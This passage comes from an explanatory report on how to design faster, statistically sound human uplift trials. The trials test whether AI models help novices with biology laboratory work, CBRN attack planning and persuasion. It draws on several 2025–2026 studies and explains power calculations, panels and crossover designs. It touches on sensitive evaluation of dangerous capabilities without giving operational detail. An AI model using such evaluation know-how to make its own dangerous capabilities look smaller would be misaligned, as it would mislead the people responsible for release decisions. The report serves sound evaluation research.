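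METR suggests that AI companies pool their contributions, or that government institutes run the trials. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI already pool money with philanthropic partners in the AI Safety Fund, which Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts at over $10 million. If spent only on uplift trials, that would pay for about five at the 2025 price, or two and a half years of METR's schedule. With pooled funding, no single company could end the series by withdrawing, but all the main funders would still have an interest in reassuring results.

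The Frontier Model Forum also helped fund the 2025 trial, and its conditions included a review that could delay publication. According to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, an independent board of biosafety and national security experts would review all results before publication and decide when to release them. Such a review makes sense when findings could help someone cause harm. The organizers of a regular series would need to agree on how long it may take and whether developers can see the main numbers in the meantime.

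Governments have much larger budgets. In October 2026, Britain announced about $134 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab and, at the same exchange rate, about $160 million more for its AI Security Institute, which regularly evaluates advanced models. The new lab will use AI to detect and monitor biological threats, which is different from running trials on people, according to the description in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026). The extra money for the institute would cover a long series of trials, but Britain did not earmark it for them in the announcement.

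### Active Site's second study

Active Site has already started to repeat its work. It committed to repeating and refining the method in its summary of the 2025 trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, but gave no dates. The MATS page refers to "a new 2026 novice uplift study", which is expected to produce chat logs, weekly notebook entries, surveys and results for each task. Collecting all of this from the start could help researchers explain the results sooner than they did for the 2025 trial.

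In the job advert *Research Protocol Technician*, Active Site offered people with little laboratory experience eight weeks of half-day work from 26 June to 21 August 2026. It then advertised the same position for 24 September to 20 November. The work covers the same areas as the core tasks of 2025. Participants work "with or without an AI" throughout. All of them can search the internet, and staff give no technical help. This is consistent with a trial that has an AI arm and a control arm, though the adverts do not describe how Active Site assigns people to them.

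The size is unclear. Both adverts mention about 40 others working alongside each participant. The two groups would total about 80 people, roughly half as many as in 2025, if that figure covers everyone in a group, or about 160 if it covers only one of the two daily shifts. The groups may also differ slightly, because the summer advert limited laboratory experience to two weeks and excluded people with advanced degrees in chemistry, while the autumn advert required only that experience be "limited" and did not exclude those chemists.

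The dates are encouraging for anyone who wants more frequent trials. The second group started 90 days after the first group started, and only 34 days after it finished. Active Site also planned a separate project for the same autumn, in which people with laboratory experience would spend 12 or 16 weeks on DNA work with AI tools. This could serve as one of the early expert pilots METR had called for, but the project's advert, *Molecular Biology Associate*, mentions no control arm, and without one the project could not measure uplift directly.

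It is doubtful so far that this is a regular series. The MATS page describes a single study for 2026, so the two groups are probably two parts of it. That study began exactly a year after the 2025 trial, but Active Site does not appear to have published any results from it by early November 2026, or to have announced dates for 2027.

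## Shorter tasks and smaller samples

A team can shorten an individual trial by giving participants less to do or by recruiting fewer of them. A shorter task changes what the trial measures, and a smaller sample makes the result less certain.

### Trials on a screen

Computer-based trials avoid the slowest parts of laboratory work because participants don't have to grow cells or share equipment. For example, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published in February 2026, describes a trial that SecureBio ran with Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI models. The trial had 57 participants and eight sets of tasks, with time limits between 90 minutes and 13 hours per task. Ten people from fields such as English, psychology and film answered six sets of written questions over two months. The other 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds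 and could program, did coding tasks or a long virology problem, usually one task each.

Novices with AI did better than the control arm on seven of the eight sets. The main reported result is that they were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure appears to be an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of right to wrong answers in each arm, so it somewhat overstates the gain. Accuracy was about 5% in the control arm and over 17% with AI, or roughly three and a half times as high.

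If everyone had used the full time allowed, the written questions would have taken about 820 hours, or two full-time weeks for each of the ten people. Forty people could have split the same work and finished in about three days, which isn't possible when the task is growing cells. At the trial's hourly rates, wages for all 57 participants would have been at most about $44,000, or about 2% of the $1.9 million that Active Site's laboratory trial cost. Still, Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, halfway through data collection, and the paper didn't appear until about nine months later. The length of the tasks explains little of that delay.

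The design had weaknesses that a faster trial should not copy. The ten people who answered the written questions alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order instead of a random one. For most sets, only two people attempted each question. Some participants also had experience testing language models.

Every 30 minutes, participants recorded their best answer so far. In the AI arm, scores kept improving on most task sets, while the control arm's scores hardly changed, so a shorter time limit would have reduced the measured uplift. Teams can use checkpoints like these to see how much uplift a shorter limit would miss, and to choose the limit for their next trial.

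### Three days in a laboratory

Laboratory tasks can also be short. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five, chosen at random, could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Each participant had up to two attempts to get bacteria to produce a particular protein, a routine procedure that takes about three days.

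Three of the five people with AI completed all the steps on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After two attempts, four people with AI and three without it had succeeded. If AI made no difference, a first-attempt result at least this favourable to AI would occur by chance about one time in four. With one success in the control group, the difference would have been statistically significant at the conventional threshold only if all five people with AI had succeeded. Experts helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates are probably higher than novices would achieve alone.

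Small pilots are better at showing how people use AI. In an early version of this one, volunteers talked to a model by voice and video, and it confidently told them to press red buttons on machines that had none. A small sample is enough to reveal that kind of error. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should mainly describe how AI changes what people do, and that formal significance tests make little sense for them. That seems right for a team deciding where a safeguard would help. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know the size of the effect, which a pilot with ten people can't measure.

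A trial with a three-day task can take much longer than three days. Romero-Severson and colleagues estimate that designing the procedure, getting ethical approval, running the experiment and interpreting the results could take weeks to months, and they consider such trials impractical to run for every new release. o1 was already a year old when their paper came out in December 2025.

### When a short task stands in for a long one

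A substitute endpoint, which medical researchers call a surrogate endpoint, is an outcome researchers measure because it is quicker, cheaper or safer to measure than the one they care about. A drug trial might measure cholesterol levels instead of heart attacks. Every misuse trial relies on substitutes to some extent, because researchers can't ask participants to make a real weapon. But an answer typed on a screen is a much more distant substitute than eight weeks of laboratory work with harmless materials.

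The Los Alamos pilot shows that even a close substitute measure can be misleading. Staff judged progress mainly by whether the bacteria grew overnight. Seven people completed every step, but a laboratory test found the protein in only five of their samples. If only samples containing the protein count as successes, there were three with AI and two without.

The radio trial from the beginning of this reference can illustrate when a gain on a short task carries over to the full task. The researchers could ask people to draw a circuit in one hour instead of building a radio in eight. Suppose 50 of the 100 people in the control arm draw a circuit that would work, and 80 of the 100 in the AI arm do. The uplift on the short task is then 30 percentage points.

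Of the 50 people who drew the circuit without AI, 20 can also solder well enough to finish a radio. If the 30 extra people in the AI arm solder just as well, 12 of them finish, and the uplift on finished radios is 12 percentage points. But these 30 could not have drawn the circuit on their own, and they may be worse at soldering too. If only three of them finish, the uplift is three points, which a trial of this size would usually miss.

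Researchers need to show that when AI improves the circuits people draw, those people also build more working radios. A correlation between good circuits and working radios is not enough, because both could come from a knack for electronics that an AI model does not supply.

In biology, the evidence suggests that much of the gain from AI on screen-based tasks can disappear in the laboratory. The Scale AI and Active Site trials both took place in 2025 and used models from the same three developers. AI more than tripled accuracy in the Scale AI trial but did not measurably increase the number of people who completed the core laboratory tasks in the Active Site trial. The comparison is imperfect because the participants and subject matter differed. Safeguards probably do not explain the difference, because the laboratory participants used models without safety classifiers.

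Active Site's trial contains a smaller example. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that, in the DNA task, people with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than people without it, but the two arms requested the correct materials at similar rates. If the trial had ended at the first request and measured speed, AI would have looked helpful.

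Shortening a task can also hide uplift. The one task set in the Scale AI trial where AI did not help was the long virology problem, on which the control arm scored 58% and the AI arm 53%. The researchers had given all participants the key scientific paper at the start, and they suspect this removed the part where AI would have helped most, finding the right literature. A team that shortens a task by supplying instructions or a reading list could accidentally do the same.

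Written plans are a common compromise, because they let a trial cover many steps of a dangerous project without anyone carrying them out. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which a team at Amazon had 527 people with limited scientific training write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used a new AI model and others used ordinary internet search. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved AI.

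The answer depended heavily on the endpoint. Experts rated the instruction in 69% of the AI-assisted chemical plans as at least equal to an expert's, and the share was at least 19% in every field. But when the team compared plans written with and without AI, only the radiological plans met its criteria for a material improvement. Grading only the AI-assisted plans would have raised concern in all four fields.

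Gupta and colleagues call the lack of any physical test their study's most fundamental limitation, since the experts were only predicting whether a plan would work. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted specialists for *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities. Many of these specialists found purely on-screen tasks "highly dubious" as a guide to realistic threats.

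Grading can also use up some of the time a short task saves. Participants in the Amazon study wrote about 700 plans, and four to six experts graded each one, for a total of at least 2,800 expert reviews. Gupta and colleagues suggest that AI models could do a first round of grading for experts to check, though a team would first have to compare the AI grades with purely human ones.

The best way to make short tasks more trustworthy would be to include them in long trials. If participants in each large laboratory trial also did a short task first, researchers could gradually learn how much of the uplift on the short task carries over to the long one. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly propose using a few large trials to find where AI helps people, then building quick tests of models around those points. Both approaches depend on slow trials to check the faster methods.

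### Where the real outcome is quick

Trials of some kinds of misuse can measure something close to the real outcome. Persuasion is one, because a conversation takes minutes and almost any adult can be its target. Commercial online panels can often supply hundreds of participants within days. The Amazon team, by contrast, needed people who had taken particular college courses but had no degree in the field, and invited over 7,000 people to get 527.

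*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a series of such experiments. In one, AI competed with 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and AI shifted them by 5.9 points more (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5). The experiment compared AI with human experts, rather than people with AI and people without it, so it was not strictly an uplift trial. But a similar set-up could test whether ordinary people become more persuasive with AI help.

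What people say after a chat is only a substitute for what they do, so the researchers ran another randomized experiment in which AI and canvassers from the same firm tried to get people to donate to charity. Laboratory trials cannot switch from a substitute endpoint to the real outcome that easily.

### How many people a trial needs

The other direct saving is to recruit fewer people. For a yes-or-no endpoint, the number needed in each arm is approximately

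$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha}\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ is the success rate without AI, $p_2$ is the rate with it, and $\bar{p}$ is the average of the two. The value of $z_{\alpha}$ depends on how strict the significance test is, and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the usual 5% level. The value of $z_{\beta}$ depends on the desired power, and is 0.84 for 80%.

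About 6.6% of the control arm in the Active Site trial completed the core tasks. For a trial designed to detect a rise of 15 percentage points from that rate, $p_1$ is 0.066, $p_2$ is 0.216 and $\bar{p}$ is 0.141. The first term in the large brackets is 0.965 and the second is 0.404. The square of their sum is about 1.87, and dividing that by $0.15^2$ gives 83.3, so the trial needs 84 people per arm.

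| Rise from a control rate of 6.6% | People per arm at the 5% level | People per arm at the 0.5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 15 percentage points (to 21.6%) | 84 | 142 |
| A doubling (to 13.2%) | 321 | 544 |

The sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference between the arms, so halving the effect a trial must detect roughly quadruples the number of people it needs. At the 2025 trial's cost per participant, a trial with the 642 people needed to detect a doubling at the 5% level would cost about $8 million. These numbers are slightly low, because the exact tests researchers often use for rare outcomes need somewhat more people.

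The sample size needed also depends on how hard the task is. Detecting a rise of 15 percentage points takes about 54 people per arm if 1% of the control arm succeeds, but about 160 if 55% does. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, and the smaller sample is one statistical reason to do so. The risk is that nobody completes the task with AI either, in which case researchers learn very little from the trial.

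A smaller sample may save less time than a team expects. Participants work in the laboratory at the same time, so halving their number does not shorten an eight-week task, though it saves money and speeds up recruitment and grading. If space is the constraint, a smaller sample could also shorten the laboratory work. With half as many people, Active Site might have had room for a four-week trial with full-day sessions, but the power to detect a rise of 15 points would have fallen from about 76% to 47%.

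The 0.5% level in the table comes from *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines drawn from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. It recommends the stricter level for new claims about what AI causes, because a young field has few results to check against and false positives could set bad precedents. It allows a looser level for direct replications and for very large, pre-registered trials. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

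The stricter 0.5% significance level makes false alarms rarer, but it also makes missed effects more common unless the trial gets bigger. A trial with 80% power at the 5% level has only about 50% power at the 0.5% level. For misuse trials, if missing a dangerous effect is worse than delaying a harmless model, a developer in a hurry should probably keep the 5% level, or even loosen it, and respond to a positive result with precautions that can later be reversed.

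### What "no significant effect" leaves open

A small trial will often miss a real effect. Suppose a developer thinks a new model is equally likely to double the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2% or to have no effect. If a trial with 40 people per arm finds no significant effect, the developer should still think there is a 47% chance that the model doubles success, because a trial of that size would miss the doubling about 84% of the time. With 321 people per arm, the same result would lower that chance to about 17%.

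If a model counts as safe unless a trial finds significant uplift, the developer has an incentive to recruit fewer people, because a smaller trial is less likely to find it. Shortening the trial to meet a launch date would also make that finding less likely, even if nobody intended it.

Reporting the upper end of the confidence interval is more useful than reporting only that a difference was not significant, because it shows the largest uplift that the data leave plausible. In the Active Site trial, the interval for the uplift ratio ended at 2.62. As a difference, the same data allow a rise of up to about seven percentage points. The trial therefore makes a 15-point rise in completing the core tasks implausible, but it cannot rule out a doubling.

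A developer can also decide in advance how much uplift it would tolerate, and treat the result as reassuring only if the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. This is a one-sided version of an equivalence test, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests considering when researchers expect little or no effect. It gives developers an incentive to run larger trials, because a trial that is too small will have an interval too wide to stay below the limit.

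The number of people needed depends on the limit. With a control rate of 6.6% and a model that makes no difference, about 97 people per arm would give an 80% chance that the upper end of a 95% interval for the difference between arms stays below ten percentage points. A limit of five points would require nearly 390 per arm. A small trial with a yes-or-no endpoint therefore cannot give a developer strong reassurance that any effect is small.

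McCaslin and colleagues ask researchers to be similarly clear about what a study does and does not have the power to show. The 2026 guidelines go further by providing a template for a complete claim, covering who took part, what they had access to, the effect and its interval, the comparison and the period. For the laboratory trial, the claim might read: "Among novices in the Boston area, eight weeks of access to mid-2025 models changed completion of the core tasks by about −1 percentage point compared with internet search alone, with a 95% interval from roughly −9 to +7." This takes no longer to write than "no significant effect" with a paragraph of caveats.

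### Getting more information from each person

Researchers who cannot recruit more people for a trial can try to learn more from each participant. A progress score distinguishes someone who failed at the last step from someone who never started, while a yes-or-no endpoint counts both simply as failures.

Scoring performance on a scale, instead of as a yes-or-no outcome, can greatly reduce the number of participants a trial needs. Suppose skill at the task follows a bell curve and AI improves everyone by the same amount. An improvement that doubles the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2% then shifts the whole curve by about 0.39 standard deviations. Detecting that shift takes about 104 people per arm with a perfectly measured score, compared with 321 with the yes-or-no endpoint. Real scores are noisier, and AI may help some people much more than others, so a team should not count on the full reduction.

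Even with scores, following the strictest advice requires a large sample. The 2026 guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when researchers have no better estimate. Detecting an effect of that size at the 0.5% significance level with 80% power takes about 170 to 300 people per arm. The median uplift study in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues had 110 people in total.

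In the Amazon study, experts scored accuracy and completeness on 11-point scales and estimated the chance of success as a percentage. A difference counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant after a correction for testing many measures and was at least 10% of the scale. The minimum size is sensible because differences too small to matter can still be statistically significant in a large study.

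The study also required the improvement to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch with AI and when they used AI to revise an existing plan. This guards against false alarms, but it would miss a model that helps a great deal with only one of the two tasks. Even if a model helps with both, two independent tests with 80% power each would both detect the effect only 64% of the time. Adopting such a rule to get a clear answer quickly also makes reassuring results more likely.

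In laboratory work, a natural score is the furthest step each person reaches. Active Site's analysis of steps assumes that they come in a fixed order and that AI changes the odds of getting further by the same factor at every step. Either assumption could be wrong. For example, a model might help people find materials but then give them bad advice about using them, and one overall figure would not show where the help stops. Getting further is also only worrying if the people who get further would eventually finish.

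Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest dividing a procedure into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the one before. Different people could then work on the segments at the same time, turning a task of several weeks into several short ones. But such a trial would miss mistakes that build up from one segment to the next, and it could make the uplift look smaller than it is. If AI raised the success rate from 80% to 90% in each of five independent segments, the chance of completing all five would rise from 33% to 59%.

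Time to completion also adds information. In Active Site's trial, the difference in success rates for growing cells fell just short of significance. But the AI arm was about six days faster on average (P = 0.02), counting those who never succeeded as taking the whole period. However, participants worked on several tasks in parallel, so their times partly depended on what they chose to do first. A faster result is also not always more dangerous, since someone planning an attack may have months to spare.

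Bayesian models can combine results from several tasks, and the laboratory trial shows how much their assumptions matter. For completing the core tasks, the simple comparison gave an uplift ratio of 0.79, suggesting slight harm. The team's combined model used the same data and gave 1.32, suggesting modest help, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

The statistical model assumes that AI's effect on one task helps predict its effect on the others. That is plausible when all the tasks involve following a laboratory procedure, but less so when an AI model is good at explaining how to grow cells and bad at designing DNA. The interval is narrower than the one from the simple comparison, partly because of this assumption. A team using such a statistical model for a release decision should specify it before seeing any results and publish the simple comparison next to it.

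## Keeping a pool of vetted participants ready

Active Site spent at least four months on preparation, which included recruiting and training people. A team that starts recruiting and training only when it gets access to a model has to repeat that work for every trial. With a standing panel, it could fill a trial in perhaps a week or two.

Nobody appears to have built a ready pool of vetted participants for uplift trials. The nearest equivalents are small groups of staff. The ten people in the Los Alamos pilot already worked for the laboratory. In the Scale AI trial, a fixed group of ten, most of them on-site staff, answered written questions for two months.

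### Deciding whom to recruit

Researchers can't recruit people who want to build weapons, so every misuse trial relies on stand-ins. Paskov and colleagues write that these are usually students, professionals and experts, whose motives and constraints differ from an attacker's. Cost also affects the choice. One interviewee used law students to study AI in legal work because practising lawyers were too expensive.

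Active Site advertised at universities, on social media and recruitment platforms, and at community events. Half of the people who joined had backgrounds in the biological sciences, about a third in other sciences or engineering, and 18% in other fields. A panel of 400 with the same mix would include only about 72 people from outside science and engineering. That is too few for a trial of people without scientific training, so the team has to decide whom to study before it starts recruiting.

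Romero-Severson and colleagues think a representative sample is probably impossible. They would welcome a varied group, because people may use AI differently, but they point out that a varied group has to be larger. Their main advice is to record as much about each participant's background as the ethics board allows. A panel makes that easier, because the team can collect the information once and check it before each trial.

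### Screening, security and consent

A team that used Active Site's two-week limit on laboratory experience would need to recheck members' experience before every trial, because they may gain more while they wait. A biology undergraduate who joins the pool in January may take a laboratory course in the spring and no longer qualify in July.

Screening could include a short reasoning test. In Active Site's control arm, people who scored higher on a nonverbal reasoning test were more likely to succeed at growing cells (P = 0.02), according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. This was one of several exploratory analyses, so it could be a fluke. But a team with the scores on file could divide strong reasoners evenly between the arms. The 2025 team balanced the arms only by whether people preferred the morning or afternoon shift.

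Vetting should include a separate check of participants' experience with AI. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that complete newcomers would show little uplift because they don't know how to use the tool, but that the same people might succeed after six months of learning. Other interviewees had screened for AI skill, balanced it across the trial arms, trained all participants, or adjusted for skill in the analysis.

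Active Site's paper suggests stronger and more frequent AI training than its four-hour course, and a panel would leave time for that training. Members could practise with AI on unrelated tasks in the months before a trial, which would partly answer METR's concern that participants are slow to learn how to use models well. All members would have to practise, because nobody would know yet who would be in the control arm. At the $26.25 an hour that Active Site now pays, ten hours of practice for 400 members would cost $105,000.

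Identity and security checks reduce the risk of giving laboratory training, or a model without safeguards, to someone dangerous. A team can do them long before a trial but would have to renew them from time to time. The checks exclude people with harmful intentions, whose abilities the trial is meant to help estimate. This matters less than it might seem, because the trial measures what people can do, and someone with harmful intentions may be no better at growing cells than anyone else.

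Members would also have to sign confidentiality agreements covering both the tasks and any unreleased models they used. If a panel draws on the universities of one city, someone who took part in the spring could tell a friend waiting for the autumn trial which materials to request. The Scale AI team gave each set of questions a code name to make cheating harder, but a few participants found questions from two public benchmarks online. A team can rarely tell whether someone has broken a confidentiality agreement, so it would be safer to prepare several versions of each task.

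If an ethics board agrees, people could consent in two stages, first to screening and being contacted, and then to a particular trial once they know what it involves. Active Site told participants that they could withdraw without penalty and keep their pay for the time they had spent. Whoever runs a panel should also tell members that they can turn down a trial without losing their place.

A retainer, a small regular payment for staying available, might keep people from leaving the pool. Paying 400 members $20 a month would cost $96,000 a year, about 5% of the price of the 2025 trial. But a retainer also attracts people who are mainly interested in money. Romero-Severson and colleagues warn that payment can attract participants with a skewed approach to the experiment, and that it should never be high enough to be coercive.

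When a trial comes up, the team should invite members in random order. If it took the first people to reply, it would get those with the most free time. The team would then assign participants to arms in a separate random draw.

### How large the panel has to be

A trial needs 168 people to detect a rise of 15 percentage points from Active Site's control rate, based on the earlier sample-size formula. If 20% drop out, the team has to start with 168 ÷ 0.8 = 210 people. Running two trials a year then requires 420 new people, and running eight requires 1,680.

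The assumed dropout rate is slightly cautious, since 25 of the 153 participants (16%) in the Active Site trial left early or missed too many sessions. Of these, 12 were in the control arm and 13 in the AI arm. If frustrated control participants had quit in larger numbers, recruiting extra people would have replaced them without removing the resulting bias.

A panel needs more members than a trial has places, because some will be busy. If 60% accept an invitation, 350 invitations fill 210 places on average, and a panel of 400 leaves some margin. Once those 210 are taken, 190 members remain. If 30% of them move away, lose interest or gain laboratory experience in the next six months, the team has to recruit 267 people to get back to 400. With a trial every six months, that is 534 recruits a year, compared with 420 for a team that recruits separately for each trial.

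On these assumptions, a standing panel increases total recruiting by about a quarter. It saves time because the recruiting happens between trials, when nobody is waiting for a result. For a developer with a launch date, the time saved is probably worth the extra recruiting. A panel makes less sense for a team that runs two trials a year on fixed dates, since it can start recruiting a few months before each one.

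The academic calendar also limits who is available. The 2025 trial took place in the summer, when students could more easily attend every weekday. A February trial would probably have to rely more on people who aren't students, so some of the difference between its results and those of a summer trial could come from the participants rather than the models.

### Why a novice can take part only once

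The central difficulty with a panel of novices is that they stop being novices by taking part, as they did in the 2025 trial after up to 156 hours of practice. Giving them a different task next time would only partly solve the problem, because someone who has learned to measure tiny volumes and keep samples sterile will use those skills in almost any biology task.

Practice can change the measured uplift in either direction. People who already know a procedure have less to learn from an AI model, but they can ask it better questions and notice when it is wrong. In the small Los Alamos pilot, the gap between the arms fell from 40 percentage points after one attempt to 20 after two. Experts gave brief advice before the second attempt, so practice was not the only cause.

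Practice also makes an effect harder to detect. If experience raised the control arm's success rate from 6.6% to 20%, detecting a 15-point difference between arms would take 138 people per arm instead of 84. The larger sample would offset some of the recruitment saved by reusing participants.

Even answering questions repeatedly can change people, an effect survey researchers call panel conditioning. Interviewers for the official US unemployment rate question each household for four months in a row, leave it alone for eight, and then return for four more. Households tend to report more unemployment in their first interview than in later ones. Part of the difference may come from households that stop answering, but people also learn how an interview works and which answers lead to more questions. Eight weeks in a laboratory would presumably change people much more than a short interview.

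The same survey suggests replacing part of the panel at regular intervals as a compromise. The table compares this with the two extremes. It assumes that 210 people start each trial, that 20% drop out each time and never return, and that the panel is already running. It leaves out the members a team would keep in reserve.

| Who takes part | New people a year for two trials | New people a year for eight trials | Where it could work |
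|---|---|---|---|
| New people every time | 420 | 1,680 | Any task for novices |
| Rotating members, each in at most two trials | 233 | 933 | Short tasks that have few skills in common |
| The same people for as long as they stay | 84 | 336 | Experts, or tasks where practice matters little |

If members rotated, each trial would have 117 newcomers and 93 people on their second trial. Comparing the two groups would show how much experience matters. But only about 93 of the newcomers would finish, roughly 47 per arm, and analyzing them alone would give about 55% power to detect the 15-point rise. A team that needs results for newcomers alone would therefore lose much of what it gained by rotating.

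Laboratory trials with novices seem to need new participants every time, which makes eight full-sized trials a year very hard to staff. Reusing participants is more promising for short tasks on a screen, provided that the questions are new and participants can't have learned the answers from earlier ones.

### Letting each person work with and without AI

Testing each person twice, once with the AI model and once without it, reduces the number of participants needed the most. This is called a within-person or crossover design. In an ordinary trial, large differences in people's ability make the comparison between groups noisier. Comparing people with themselves removes much of that noise.

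The saving depends on $\rho$, the correlation between a person's scores with and without AI. It is 0 if one score says nothing about the other, and 1 if people keep exactly the same distance from the average in both. Assume that scores vary equally in both conditions, with variance $\sigma^2$. In a two-arm trial with $N$ people split evenly, the variance of the estimated uplift is $4\sigma^2/N$. If $M$ people each work under both conditions, it is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)/M$. Setting the two equal gives the number of people who provide the same precision:

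$$M = \frac{1-\rho}{2}\,N$$

At $\rho = 0.5$, a within-person trial needs a quarter as many people as a two-arm trial. In the earlier calculation, detecting a shift of 0.39 standard deviations with a perfectly measured score took 104 people per arm, or 208 in total, so a within-person trial would need 52. Even if the two scores were unrelated, it would need half as many people as a two-arm trial, because each person provides two results.

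The formula is for scores on a scale, so it does not apply directly to a yes-or-no endpoint such as finishing the core laboratory tasks. The design also takes longer because each person does two rounds of work. A laboratory trial with two eight-week rounds would last 16 weeks. The design can speed up a trial only if the tasks are short or recruiting is the main bottleneck.

Half of the participants should start with AI and half without it, so that general practice benefits both conditions equally. This works only if the first round raises second-round scores by the same amount in both orders. Suppose people score 40 points without AI and 50 with it, a true uplift of 10, and everyone gains 8 points from practice in the second round. People who start without AI score 40 and then 58. People who start with AI score 50, and if remembering what they learned from the model adds another 6 points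 in the second round, they then score 54 without it. The average is 54 points with AI and 47 without, so the measured uplift is 7 instead of 10.

The error can also go the other way. People who relied on the model in the first round may have learned less than they would have on their own. If that lowers their second-round scores by 6 points, the measured uplift is 13.

Drug researchers handle a similar problem by waiting until the first drug has left the body. Waiting helps much less here, because people don't forget within a few weeks how to grow cells. A team that suspects lasting learning can ignore the second round, but that leaves an ordinary two-arm trial with 52 people, a quarter of the number it needs.

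The design works best with many short, varied tasks and people who already know the field. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial of this kind. Sixteen software developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years, so one more task was unlikely to teach them much about their own project. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, although they believed afterward that it had made them about 20% faster.

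The ten people who answered written questions for Scale AI also worked under both conditions, which *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes as a way to control for differences in ability and background. But they were novices, so they probably learned something over the two months, which would have affected both conditions, though not necessarily equally.

### Participants who get better at using AI

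A panel can hold biology experience roughly constant by recruiting new novices, but each year's recruits will know more about AI. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of these figures. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup, possibly because they knew of earlier gaps between perceived and actual gains, and an initial look at respondents' public work suggested that the highest estimates were too high.

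The survey can't show how much of the reported gain came from better models and how much from more skilled users. A series of uplift trials has the same problem. If uplift rises from 5 points in one trial to 15 in the next, part of the increase may come from the second group knowing how to use chatbots.

A team could tell better models apart from better users by giving some of the new participants the old model. If their gain over the control arm is larger than last year's participants got with the same model, the users have probably improved. This would require starting about 105 more people so that about 84 finish, and the developer would have to keep the old model running unchanged. A cheaper option is to give every new participant the same short test of AI skill and report uplift separately for high and low scorers.

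Selecting people with the same level of AI skill every year would make the models easier to compare, but the panel would gradually stop resembling the public. If the purpose is to judge a release, the team should let the panel's AI skill rise as it does among the people the panel is meant to represent.

### Control participants who use AI secretly

One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expects cheating to be much more of a problem in uplift trials than in drug trials, because people in the control arm usually can't get the drug being tested but may have a chatbot on their phone.

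Active Site took several steps to keep the control arm from using AI. Participants worked on laptops and phones that the team supplied, with AI tools blocked on both the devices and the network, and the two arms worked in separate rooms. Participants were not supposed to study the tasks at home. In an exit survey, four of the 76 people in the control arm admitted using AI, in at most a quarter of their sessions. Excluding them did not change any conclusion, but others may have used AI without admitting it.

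Cheating usually makes uplift look smaller. If 10% of the control arm use AI and benefit fully from it, a true rise from 6.6% to 21.6% looks like a rise from 8.1% to 21.6%, and detecting it takes 108 people per arm instead of 84. In a misuse trial, underestimating uplift is the dangerous error because it makes the model appear safer than it is.

People who worked on uplift trials suggested to Paskov and colleagues that teams could address rule-breaking by monitoring AI use, keeping the arms apart, or offering an amnesty after the trial, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without a penalty. In a standing panel, members who hope for another invitation have a reason to stay silent, so the team would have to promise that a confession won't affect future invitations. That promise would also weaken the deterrent against breaking the rules.

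Excluding control participants who admit to using AI can also bias the result. They may have turned to AI because they were stuck, and removing them would then leave the control arm with stronger participants than the AI arm. It is safer to keep them in the main analysis and then check whether the result changes without them, as Active Site did.

Bonuses make participants try harder, as a determined attacker would, but they also give the control arm a reason to cheat. The Scale AI team paid an hourly rate, with no reward for performance, to most of the people who answered its written questions, and argued that they therefore had little reason to cheat. The team logged all AI use on its own platform but couldn't rule out use elsewhere.

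### Volunteers who refuse to work without AI

Some people decline to take part in a trial because they might be assigned to the control arm. METR (2026) had this problem when, starting in August 2025, it repeated its developer trial with newer tools. The follow-up had 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and over 800 tasks.

More developers than before were unwilling to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without it. One developer completed none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse, though it thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

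The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because the missing people and tasks are those AI was expected to help most. Some developers also did other work while an AI agent ran, which made their time hard to measure.

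A standing panel could develop the same bias without anyone noticing. Active Site excluded people who refused random assignment, as any randomized trial must. If more and more applicants refuse because they depend on AI, those who remain will care less about it and may use it less well. A team should record how many applicants refuse and why, and compare their AI experience with that of the people who join.

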